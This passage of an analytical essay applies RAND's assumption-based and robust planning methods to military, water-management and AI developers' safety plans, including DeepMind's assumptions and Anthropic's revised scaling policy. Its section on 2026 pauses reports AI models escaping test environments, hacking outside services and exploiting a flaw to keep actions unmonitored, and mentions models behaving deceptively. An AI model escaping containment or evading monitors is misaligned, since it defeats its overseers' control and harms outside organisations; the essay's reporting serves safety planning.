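A hedge can also provoke the failure it is meant to prepare for. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. Similarly, an army that openly practised fighting without its long-range weapons might encourage an enemy to invest in defences against them. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners may sometimes have to prepare a hedge in secret, or delay it until shaping starts to fail.

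Dewar writes in his book that the Army changed the doctrine to stress the importance of keeping its lead in long-range weapons. If so, the exercise had a real effect. But he dates the finding to 1987, three years before the document RAND analysed in the published case, so he may be combining two rounds of work. By 2002 he thought the assumption had become more secure. Twenty years later, Russian jamming made American satellite-guided shells and rockets much less accurate in Ukraine. The failure was partial and came slightly after the 25 to 30 years the survey covered, but it supports the judgment that the assumption was vulnerable.

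### How to find what a plan leaves unsaid

Dewar and colleagues print nine of the 23 assumptions as examples and describe only the implicit ones as arguably important. This is plausible because, as at Shell, an assumption is easier to question once it is on paper. The planners hadn't recognised some of the implicit assumptions, such as the one about parity in long-range weapons. They had suppressed others, such as the assumption that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years, which is awkward to question in an Army document.

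One way to find such assumptions is to look for sentences that record a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is one, because an army that stresses offense gives something else up, and a reader can ask what conditions would make that the right choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, because every army wants good soldiers.

In the mid-1990s, RAND applied a more systematic version of its method to Force XXI, the Army's concept for the early twenty-first century. The researchers collected sentences containing the word "will", which Army writers used both for predictions about the world and for what the Army intended to do. They sorted the sentences into those two groups and tried to link each prediction to an action with the word "therefore". They added this step, which Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) call "rationalization", because Force XXI was still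 incomplete.

Among the sentences left over, a prediction with no action often means that somebody has yet to make a decision, and an action with no stated reason usually rests on an implicit assumption. For instance, the Army planned to link all its new systems' sensors directly to its weapons, apparently because it assumed that a shorter time between detecting a target and firing was always better. This assumption is easy to doubt once it is written down, since soldiers could fire before checking whether the target is friendly.

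An action may have several possible reasons, so an outsider can easily infer the wrong assumption behind it. RAND's researchers therefore checked the implicit assumptions with the people responsible for Force XXI. The Army then sent its planners all 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions, and more than 80% of them replied. They suggested about three dozen more, including "The Army will be able to afford Force XXI". They also widely rejected a written assumption that Asia would need the most attention, which had been added because of one person's comment on a draft. Anyone can look for the assumptions in a published plan, including an AI developer's safety plan, but the results are less certain without access to the people who wrote it.

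The biggest weakness the researchers found in Force XXI concerned "operations other than war", such as peacekeeping. The Army assumed that well-trained combat units could switch to this work if they had enough time and resources. It also predicted that the work would require many people, but it planned no action in response, and elsewhere it hoped to replace people with technology. About six years later, American forces in Iraq had too few soldiers for the aftermath of the invasion. A different headquarters wrote the invasion plan, but the case shows that an organisation can identify a weak assumption and not fix it in time.

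### When signposts mislead

A signpost has to be both clear and genuine, and clear ones were hard to find for the political worlds. For example, if the United Nations takes charge of one new conflict, that does not show whether it is replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues think that even taking charge of three of the next four conflicts would not settle the question.

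A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the United Nations would lead in 60% of new conflicts if it were taking over, and in 30% if it were not. If it leads in three of the next four, the odds that it is taking over rise by a factor of

(0.6³ × 0.4) ÷ (0.3³ × 0.7) ≈ 4.6.

A planner who began with a 10% estimate that the assumption would fail should now be at about 34%. That is a large change, but the assumption is still more likely to hold than to fail. The planners would therefore need to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to act on, or they would argue about it while the evidence came in.

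Signposts that an opponent can fake are even less useful. If a country would stage a failed test of a new air defence whether or not the system worked, an observer can't learn from the failure whether it works. Planners can reduce this problem by choosing signposts that are expensive to fake, such as the deployment of a whole system.

Political signposts can be clear in hindsight. Dewar and colleagues retell an example from Schwartz's book, in which Shell was considering an expensive platform for Troll, a North Sea gas field, and assumed that gas prices would stay high. Western European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, but they might drop the limit if relations improved, and prices could then fall. Shell's planners identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan as possible leaders of a Soviet reform, and in 1985 Gorbachev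 brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser. The story would be stronger evidence if it also named everyone else the planners were watching.

### What the method can't do

Assumption-Based Planning is a way to repair existing plans, not create new ones. It doesn't cover what to do if every assumption holds, and it isn't useful until an organisation has made difficult choices. RAND's researchers discovered the need for such choices when they tried the method on the Army's list of desirable new equipment. The list had no budget limit at that stage, so the Army had given nothing up, and the researchers could find only very general assumptions in it. The method became useful after the Army had cut the list to fit its budget.

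The method also mostly considers one failure at a time. With *M* ways for an assumption to fail, there are 2ᴹ − 1 combinations, which is 15 for the four Army worlds but more than eight million for 23. Dewar and colleagues therefore examine combinations only when they have a clear reason to. This keeps the work manageable, but assumptions can fail together, as several behind the invasion of Iraq did, and each of those failures made the others worse. Researchers have since developed quantitative methods based on this one, some of which use computers to test a plan against thousands of futures.

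Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can "prove" the value of a planning method. Following one plan over time can't prove it either, unless someone follows a competing plan alongside it. They suggest asking whether planners find the method useful, and by that standard they call it a success. This is a weak test, since Shell's internal consultants were also popular and their methods didn't last.

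In one anecdote in Dewar's book, he told a manufacturing company's head of planning in late 2000 that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. One began before the company had finished considering it. Dewar concludes that the downturn did not take the company entirely by surprise, although it was not fully prepared.

Outside RAND, Echevarria recommended in 2001 that the American military adapt the method for developing new concepts. He criticized a concept that assumed commanders could combine every form of national power in one rapid operation, although blockades and sanctions usually take a long time to work. The Project on Defense Alternatives opposes the wider style of planning that RAND began to promote in the late 1980s, arguing that "uncertainty hawks" used vague future dangers to keep military spending high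 when there were few actual threats. Assumption-Based Planning is open to this abuse because an event only has to be plausible to make an assumption vulnerable, and a determined planner can always think of another plausible event. Dewar and colleagues recommend ranking assumptions by probability as well as importance, but only when the list is too long.

RAND later tried the method on the public debate over counterterrorism. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, a 2008 briefing by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, describes two sets of workshops on whether it could help groups that disagree strongly to debate the subject more systematically. The subject arouses strong emotions and involves deep uncertainty, which means the parties can't agree on the probabilities or on the right model of events. They may still be able to agree on what each strategy assumes, which would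 improve the debate but not necessarily the strategy. Dewar also co-wrote the briefing, so this was not an independent test.

Independent researchers could test the first two steps without waiting decades. They could take plans that are already ten or twenty years old, remove the names, and give them to two groups who don't know what happened next. One group would use RAND's method and the other would look for weaknesses without it. The researchers could then count how many of the failed assumptions each group had found and how many false alarms it had raised.

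## The assumptions that carry Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety plans

RAND's method is useful only for plans that reflect difficult choices, and two AI developers have published such plans. In April 2025, Google DeepMind set out which safety research it would pursue and which risks it would leave for later. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, but dropped that promise in February 2026.

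### The five assumptions DeepMind lists

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes DeepMind's plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan concentrates on people who misuse such AI and on AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. To prevent misuse, DeepMind would test each model for dangerous abilities, then guard it against theft and restrict who can use it. To address misalignment, its researchers first try to train a model that behaves as intended, using "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't check alone. In case this fails, they treat the model like a possibly disloyal employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

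Shah and colleagues list four background assumptions in their summary and add one more, about the current paradigm, in the body of the paper:

1. The current paradigm continues. Developers will go on improving AI mainly through more computing power and data, through learning and search, and through more efficient algorithms. This supports DeepMind's choice of methods that fit into today's training process.
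2. There is no human ceiling. AI won't stop improving when it matches the best people. This supports using AI to supervise AI, and eventually to do most safety research.
3. Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI could arrive by 2030. This supports "anytime" measures, which the company could put in place at short notice, over research that might take many years.
4. Progress may accelerate as AI automates research. This supports using AI to speed up safety research as well.
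5. Progress is approximately continuous. General abilities won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This supports testing the plan step by step and leaving the risks of much more capable AI for later.

RAND's remaining steps turn such a list into things a company could watch for and do. The entries below are illustrations, not DeepMind's own.

| Assumption | Event that would break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
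| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The current paradigm continues | A new kind of AI overtakes large trained networks | A system of another kind matches leading models on broad tests at a fraction of the cost | Agree with other developers to test any new method for safety before scaling it up | Fund some research that doesn't depend on the paradigm, such as formal proofs about software |
| No human ceiling | AI stops improving near the level of the best experts | Extra computing power no longer raises scores once models reach expert level in many fields | Agree on limits to superhuman abilities in dangerous fields, since failure would be welcome | Keep enough human safety researchers for the work that AI can't take over |
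| Timelines are uncertain | Strong evidence emerges that powerful AI is decades away | Forecasts that use different methods converge on a late date | Support limits on the growth of training runs, which would make a late date likelier | Start research that needs ten years |
| Progress may accelerate | Scarce chips or slow experiments keep automated research from speeding up | AI does most of a laboratory's research, but its models improve no faster | Cap the computing power that AI researchers can use without human approval | Hire for a longer period of human-led safety work |
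| Progress is approximately continuous | One new training method improves many abilities at once | A model beats its forecast on several broad tests by more than 20 percentage points | Increase computing power in small steps and test after each one | Contain every new model as if it were much more capable than forecast |

The middle three assumptions are possibilities that DeepMind can't rule out. If AI stops at human level, takes until 2060 or never speeds up its own development, the company will have prepared for dangers that didn't come and neglected some slower research, but most of its methods will still work. The plan depends more heavily on the paradigm and continuity assumptions.

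The current paradigm could stall or be replaced. If it stalls, Shah and colleagues expect their plan to fail gracefully, because AI would also stop becoming more dangerous. If it is replaced, many of their methods would no longer be appropriate, and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They think neither is likely by 2030. Computing power, data and better algorithms have driven most past progress, companies have invested heavily in continuing it, and one study found that a training run using 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4 should be technically feasible by 2030. These are good reasons to expect the paradigm to last at the present pace of research. They are weaker if AI accelerates research, a possibility DeepMind also takes seriously, because automated researchers might find in two years an alternative that would have taken people twenty.

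DeepMind thinks its tests will keep up with its models because it assumes that progress will be continuous. Shah and colleagues allow for jumps that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They report that general ability, averaged over many tests, has grown fairly smoothly, and that models rarely go from guessing to more than 90% accuracy on a task in a single step. But in one study they cite, forecasts of scores on broad tests were wrong by up to 20 percentage points when computing power rose tenfold.

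An error of that size could matter a great deal, because most of the dangers DeepMind worries about involve complex plans. An AI that completes each step of a ten-step plan 70% of the time will finish the plan in about 3% of attempts (0.7¹⁰). At 90% per step, it will finish in about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Test scores don't measure the reliability of each step this directly, but a moderate error in predicting a test score could still mean a large error in predicting what a model can carry out.

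The continuity assumption also concerns progress per unit of computing power and research effort, not progress per month. Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model to ask whether monthly progress could speed up sharply. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, λ the strength of the effect of extra research effort, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then

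growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β),

so each improvement speeds up the next if λ is greater than β. For chess programs, which have the best data, the ratio λ/β is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That suggests a slowdown. The median estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, but they are too uncertain to settle the matter. The model ignores the experiments that researchers have to run, so it may exaggerate the speed of progress, but it also ignores growth in the number of computers, which would raise it.

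If research became ten times as fast, a year's progress at the current pace would take about five weeks. An eight-week safety review would then finish too late, after about a year and a half's worth of progress.

### What the list leaves out

Shah and colleagues answer that safety research would speed up too, because AI can help with tasks that both kinds of research share, such as running experiments and creating datasets. They state this assumption elsewhere in the paper but leave it off the list. There is already some evidence against it. Anthropic (2026) reports that studies of biological risk, including a laboratory trial it supported, take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

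The plans also mention three other assumptions in passing. The first is that other developers will adopt similar protections against misuse, since otherwise criminals will use the least secure model. The second is that dangerous abilities will come from large models that a few companies control, not from combinations of small parts that anyone can rebuild. The third is that models will remain poor at learning new concepts while they work. This matters because a model that learned a great deal after its training might also change its goals.

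Shah and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as one reason to think models are poor at this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5% on the original version. A model may solve the puzzles without the kind of learning that would change its goals, so the score doesn't show that the danger has arrived. But DeepMind put off dealing with the risk partly because of a weakness that this benchmark no longer shows, so it should reconsider that decision.

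The argument also depends on two unstated assumptions. One is that when a method fails during testing, somebody will see it fail and the failure will do little damage. Shah and colleagues need this assumption because they count on repeated testing to reveal mistaken assumptions as AI improves, yet they reject observing a harm and then fixing it when the harm could be severe, since even the first case might be a catastrophe.

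In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The damage was far below what DeepMind calls severe, so the incident did not contradict the assumption, but the harm came from the test itself. OpenAI later conceded in a technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. DeepMind also expects users to discover abilities that its staff have missed, but users can do this only with released models, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the attack to an unreleased one.

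The other inferred assumption is that DeepMind will have time to wait. Its researchers plan to prepare protections according to forecasts of when a model will become dangerous, but models will sometimes become dangerous sooner than forecast. If the paradigm changed, the researchers would have to rethink most of the plan. In both cases the company would have to hold back a more capable model while its safety work caught up. Karnofsky stated this assumption when he gave Magma 6 to 24 months. Shah and colleagues don't list it. They treat racing between developers as a governance matter outside the paper's scope, though they note that one developer's restraint may accomplish little if a careless one races ahead.

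Plans that rely on monitoring also depend on the assumption that models' reasoning will stay readable enough to reveal unsafe behaviour, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes clear.

### Anthropic's pledge as a contingency plan

Anthropic, unlike DeepMind, began with a public commitment in September 2023 "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under that original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

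Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had most of the parts of a military contingency plan. The triggers were model abilities, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous weapon. The responses were sets of safeguards against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic also committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about models that capable.

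Karnofsky made the general case for policies like this in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argued that people can support them without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent, as long as they agree that certain capabilities would call for certain protections. Karnofsky (2024) later stated the commitment in general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if needed.

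Such a commitment is conditional, so a developer can make one without forecasting when a dangerous ability will arrive. However, people who disagree about the timing may later disagree about whether the ability has arrived.

Anthropic ran into this problem with biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Suppose a dangerous model passes such a test 99% of the time, and a knowledgeable but harmless one passes 80% of the time. If the company starts with a 10% estimate that its model is dangerous, a failed test lowers the estimate to about 0.6%, while a pass raises it only to about 12%. (These figures are invented.)

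Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold that required them. Planners of the Iraq invasion, by contrast, kept their assumptions until someone powerful removed them. But Anthropic could take the cautious course because ASL-3 was not very burdensome. A long pause under the same uncertainty would have been a far greater burden, and the company would have had only ambiguous test results to justify it.

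### What the pledge assumed about competitors

Anthropic could keep its promise without falling behind only if its competitors accepted similar limits before the promise became a burden. It said openly that it wanted its policy to start a "race to the top" in which other companies adopted similar policies. It expected that one company alone probably couldn't provide some later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by states, and it hoped that by the time these were needed, governments would see the danger and help to coordinate.

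Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But a rival can publish such a plan and still keep developing its models when Anthropic stops.

The assumption that rivals would accept similar limits was load-bearing, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and influence over the field. It was also vulnerable, because one well-funded rival could make it false by carrying on. Anthropic mainly responded by trying to shape events through its example and advocacy, and it changed the promise when that didn't achieve enough.

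### Version 3.0 and its critics

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

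Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made a weak case for others to act, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards were very hard to achieve alone. For example, RAND had described its highest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

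The company deserves some credit for announcing the change before it reached those levels. But its three reasons explain why it might fail to meet the safeguards, not why it should keep training if it fails. Under the original policy, that failure was the reason to pause. To justify continuing, the company also has to claim that pausing unilaterally would not make the world safer.

A small calculation shows how strong that claim is. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful company has a 1% chance. If all four continue, the total risk is

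1 − 0.98³ × 0.99 ≈ 6.8%.

If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%. Stopping increases the overall risk only if it raises each rival's risk from 2% to more than about 2.3%, so showing that the rivals would carry on isn't enough to show that stopping makes things worse. Their risk could rise if they hired the careful company's staff, lost access to its safety research or faced less pressure to be careful.

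Whoever estimates this effect at the company has an interest in the answer, a bias that Karnofsky had warned of in his nearcast. A fixed pledge guards against this bias better than one that depends on the company's lead. Critics can also reply that a promise to pause only from a comfortable lead doesn't apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

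The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more broadly that companies should act as though they had made the commitments people might have written in 2020. One example is a promise to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and companies haven't paused.

This is too easy in hindsight, because the author knows which triggers models have met and can choose those. Researchers have also learned more about such behaviour since 2020, and may have good reasons to find some of it less alarming than it once sounded. But people can explain away almost any trigger after it has been met, which is why they write triggers down in advance.

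Much of the dispute arises because the policy was both a plan and a promise. A good planner changes a plan when an assumption it depends on fails, and by that standard Anthropic acted sensibly. But people rely on a promise because they expect its maker to keep it even when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic could have avoided some of the confusion by stating in 2023 which rivals had to accept limits, and by what date, for the pledge to remain in force. Since February it has treated the policy more like a plan, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four further versions by 8 July.

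### The pauses of 2026

Within months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments anyway, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's work stoppage was larger.

| What stopped | How long | What led to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that a model might have crossed a written threshold |
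| OpenAI's largest planned training run | On hold until 28 August | The same two causes |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Apparently, evaluations in which its models had breached three organisations |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | A model in training found a way onto the internet |
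| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards |

Only OpenAI's August pauses were clearly connected to a written trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, regardless of release plans. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* cites both the attack and preliminary evidence that the upcoming GPT-6 Astra might meet this threshold for cybersecurity.

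The threshold alone may or may not have been enough. OpenAI paused some uses of its frontier models in research immediately after the attack, which suggests that the incident mattered more. The company classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, began releasing it two days later, and limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The written rule led to the safeguards OpenAI had promised, but not to another pause.

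The September pause followed a model's use of a faulty network setting to get out of the offline copy of the web that OpenAI had built for training, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. The company fixed these and resumed training without live internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors.

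Two outside reviewers, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in October that earlier in the year they had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

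Incidents seem to prompt companies to act more reliably than thresholds do, probably because a company can attribute a test result to measurement error, but not a break-in. But waiting for an incident means acting after the harm, so a company can't do that if the first one might be severe. OpenAI has started to write down more of its rules. On 28 September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

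No one yet knows whether companies will keep to such rules under pressure. Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the higher safety levels, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

### An assumption both plans depend on

DeepMind's plan depends heavily on other companies, which is easy to miss when reading its list of assumptions separately from Anthropic's announcement. If a new paradigm arrives, DeepMind's fallback is to reconsider its approach, but it will have time to do so only if its competitors also slow down or it is well ahead of them. Anthropic, one of those competitors, has withdrawn its promise to stop. Anthropic's policy is therefore some of the best evidence about an essential part of DeepMind's plan.

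The pauses of 2026 are early evidence of how long a developer can wait. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold. In September, it stopped its most advanced training for 11 days, about 6% of the six-month minimum that Karnofsky gave Magma. A company can fix a network or add monitors in 11 days, but it can't develop a new alignment method.

DeepMind could add "we can wait" to its list of assumptions and treat it like the others. One signpost, a rival dropping its pledge to pause, has already appeared. An agreement between developers on the pace of progress, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for in September, would be a shaping action. As a hedge, DeepMind could work out the longest pause it could sustain and identify every protection that would take longer to build. It would have to start work on those now, even if the danger they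 address still seems remote.

But an outsider may have misread the plan. RAND's researchers took their list back to the Army's planners, who rejected some of it. DeepMind's staff might likewise answer that they have already agreed how long they would hold a model back, and under what conditions. If so, they could publish the figure, which would help other developers decide how long to wait.

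## A California water plan tested against many futures, and AI plans made for one

A company can check a single assumption, such as "we can wait", but plans often fail because several assumptions fail together, as they did in Iraq. Assumption-Based Planning mostly omits such combinations because there are too many for people to work through. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed using computers to search them. Planners using their method, Robust Decision Making, test a plan against hundreds or even millions of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it.

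### Planning without agreed probabilities

Lempert and colleagues designed the method for deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities, the right model of events, or how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. People planning for transformative AI face all three problems. They disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research, when transformative AI will arrive, and whether delaying it by a decade would count as a success.

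Analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the plan that suits their prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this can end in gridlock, because people argue about the projections instead of the solutions, or in overconfidence, because they choose a solution that works only if the projection is right. Robust Decision Making starts with a plan, often one that an organisation already has, and proceeds in a cycle:

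1. The people involved agree on the goals, the uncertainties and the available options.
2. Analysts run a computer model to calculate how the plan would perform in each of many futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They use those conditions to design better plans, compare the plans, and repeat the cycle if necessary.

Lempert and colleagues describe the model as "mapping assumptions to consequences". Planners can use it to calculate what a plan would cost if rainfall fell by 15% and a building programme ran five years late, without having to predict whether that will happen or estimate how likely it is.

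A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of the different parties. It may do less well than a specialised plan in the future that most people expect. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the opposing sides. They tried fixed strategies ranging from no change in policy to a crash effort, and none was robust. A strategy that set an environmental target, but relaxed it if the cost became too high, did better.

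### The Inland Empire's water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale and treats wastewater in a part of Southern California where suburbs were rapidly replacing farms. In 2005, just over half its water came from local groundwater, a third from imports, and about 1% from recycled wastewater. That year it planned to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water more than sixfold by 2025. The agency was confident this would be enough if the climate stayed the same, but it hadn't considered what would happen if the climate changed.

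RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how David Groves, Robert Lempert and colleagues tested the plan. They adapted an existing water-flow simulation to the region. Climate scientists supplied projections based on 21 climate models, which suggested that winter precipitation could rise by about 10% by 2030 but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The team also varied such things as how quickly the agency would complete its projects, how much rain would soak into the ground, and how badly climate change would affect imports.

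For each future, they added the cost of supplying water to the cost of any shortages. They priced a shortage at what the agency would probably pay for extra imports in a drought, about 2.5 times the current price. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, which was 20% more than it expected to pay if all its assumptions held. In one of the futures, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages $1.9 billion, for a total of $5.3 billion.

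The plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 futures. The team used these futures to find weaknesses, and nobody had assigned them probabilities. The team also included only futures in which precipitation declined, and the plan did well in the wetter ones, so the result does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

A statistical search then showed that high costs depended on a combination of three conditions:

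- precipitation fell by at least 10%;
- the share of it that reached the aquifers fell by at least 3%;
- climate change reduced imports more than expected.

The plan should do reasonably well if only one or two of these occur, so a planner who examined one failed assumption at a time might have approved it.

Such a rule rarely separates failures from successes perfectly, so analysts check what share of all failures it captures and what share of the futures it picks out are failures. In an invented example, a rule picks out 100 futures, and the plan fails in 85 of them. If the plan fails in 120 futures overall, the rule captures 71% of the failures (85 ÷ 120), and 85% of the futures it picks out are failures. Adding more conditions usually makes the rule more precise, but it then misses more failures and is harder to explain to a board.

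### What the agency changed

The team compared the 2005 plan with eight alternatives. Four added improvements immediately and then stayed fixed. In the other four, the agency would also check every five years how far supply exceeded demand, and save more water and capture more storm water if the margin became too small.

| Plan | Futures out of 200 in which it cost too much |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 plan, never updated | Nearly 120 |
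| 2005 plan with updates | About 30 |
| 2005 plan with more storage for dry years, faster recycling and updates | 25 |
| 2005 plan with every improvement made at once | Almost none |

According to Lempert and colleagues, the agency chose the plan with 25 failures. The updates eliminated about 90 failures, while the extra storage and recycling eliminated only about five more. Making every improvement at once would have been safer still, but it might have taken too much staff time and community goodwill.

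Counting failures doesn't show how bad they are, because a future that costs $3.8 billion counts the same as one that costs $5.3 billion. The model also assumes that managers will notice a shrinking margin and act on it. The planners of the Iraq war kept their assumptions for months after the evidence contradicted them, so the advantage of updating could be smaller in practice.

Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency build agreement, even among people who doubted climate change. This is plausible, because a sceptic could support a cheap precaution without accepting any forecast. But the agency was also lucky that it could expect to save money by acting early, as well as reduce risk. RAND notes that the agency expected many local water sources to become cheaper than imports. An AI company usually can't count on saving money by hiring people for a future that may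 not come.

Other water agencies have since adopted similar methods. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that Metropolitan, which supplies the Inland Empire's imported water, has used them to test its long-term plans since 2010. In *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley*, Miro (2022) tested a neighbouring district's supply and demand in 1,872 futures and identified signposts that would show when to change the plan.

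### What someone would have to believe

Robust Decision Making can also show which beliefs would justify a choice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. Congress responded with a federal guarantee against very large losses, and in 2007 debated whether to renew it. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money.

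RAND's researchers ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay afterwards if there were no guarantee. The government's estimates had assumed that Congress would pay nothing. Lempert and colleagues point out that almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed the result. Congress renewed the guarantee, though it may have had other reasons.

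The researchers showed that the estimate depended on what a future Congress would do. No calculation could have settled that question, but once people knew this, they could argue about the assumption directly. Disputes about AI timelines might also benefit from showing which assumptions the estimates depend on.

### Changing course in the Netherlands

Dutch water planners use adaptive pathways to decide in advance when to change a plan. They draw something like a railway map, in which each line is a measure such as raising a dike. Each line ends where the measure would stop meeting its goal, and the map shows which other lines the planners could switch to. In the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water, they look as far ahead as 2100 and review the main decisions every six years.

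The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, shows why some planners base decisions on conditions instead of dates. Engineers designed it to cope with about 50 centimetres of sea-level rise. The sea would reach that limit in 100 years if it rose by 5 millimetres a year, and in 50 years if it rose by 10. If a replacement takes 25 years to plan and build, the government has 75 years to decide in the first case and 25 in the second. People who disagree about the climate can still agree on the limit, and they can measure the sea to see how fast it is rising.

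Planners also have to keep later options open, for example by leaving land beside a dike free so that engineers can widen the dike if needed. This costs some money now, but much less than widening every dike immediately.

### Three plans for an AI company

An invented example shows how these ideas apply to AI timelines. A company can put all its safety staff on measures that will be ready by 2028 (the sprint plan), focus on training researchers and building new fields (the long-term plan), or split its effort between the two (the mixed plan). The table gives the benefit of each plan, on an arbitrary scale, for three possible arrival dates of transformative AI.

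| Plan | 2028 | 2033 | 2045 | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | 60 | 35 | 15 | 65 |
| Long-term | 5 | 45 | 80 | 55 |
| Mixed | 40 | 42 | 55 | 25 |

A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan for the same future, as in Shell's phantom scenarios. Here, each future is a different arrival date for transformative AI. If it arrives in 2045, the best plan is worth 80 and the sprint 15, so the sprint's regret is 65. The mixed plan's regrets for the three dates are 20, 3 and 25. It is not the best plan for any of them, but its largest regret is less than half that of either alternative.

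A company that trusts its forecasts can calculate expected values instead. If it gives the three dates probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the sprint is worth

0.6 × 60 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.15 × 15 = 47,

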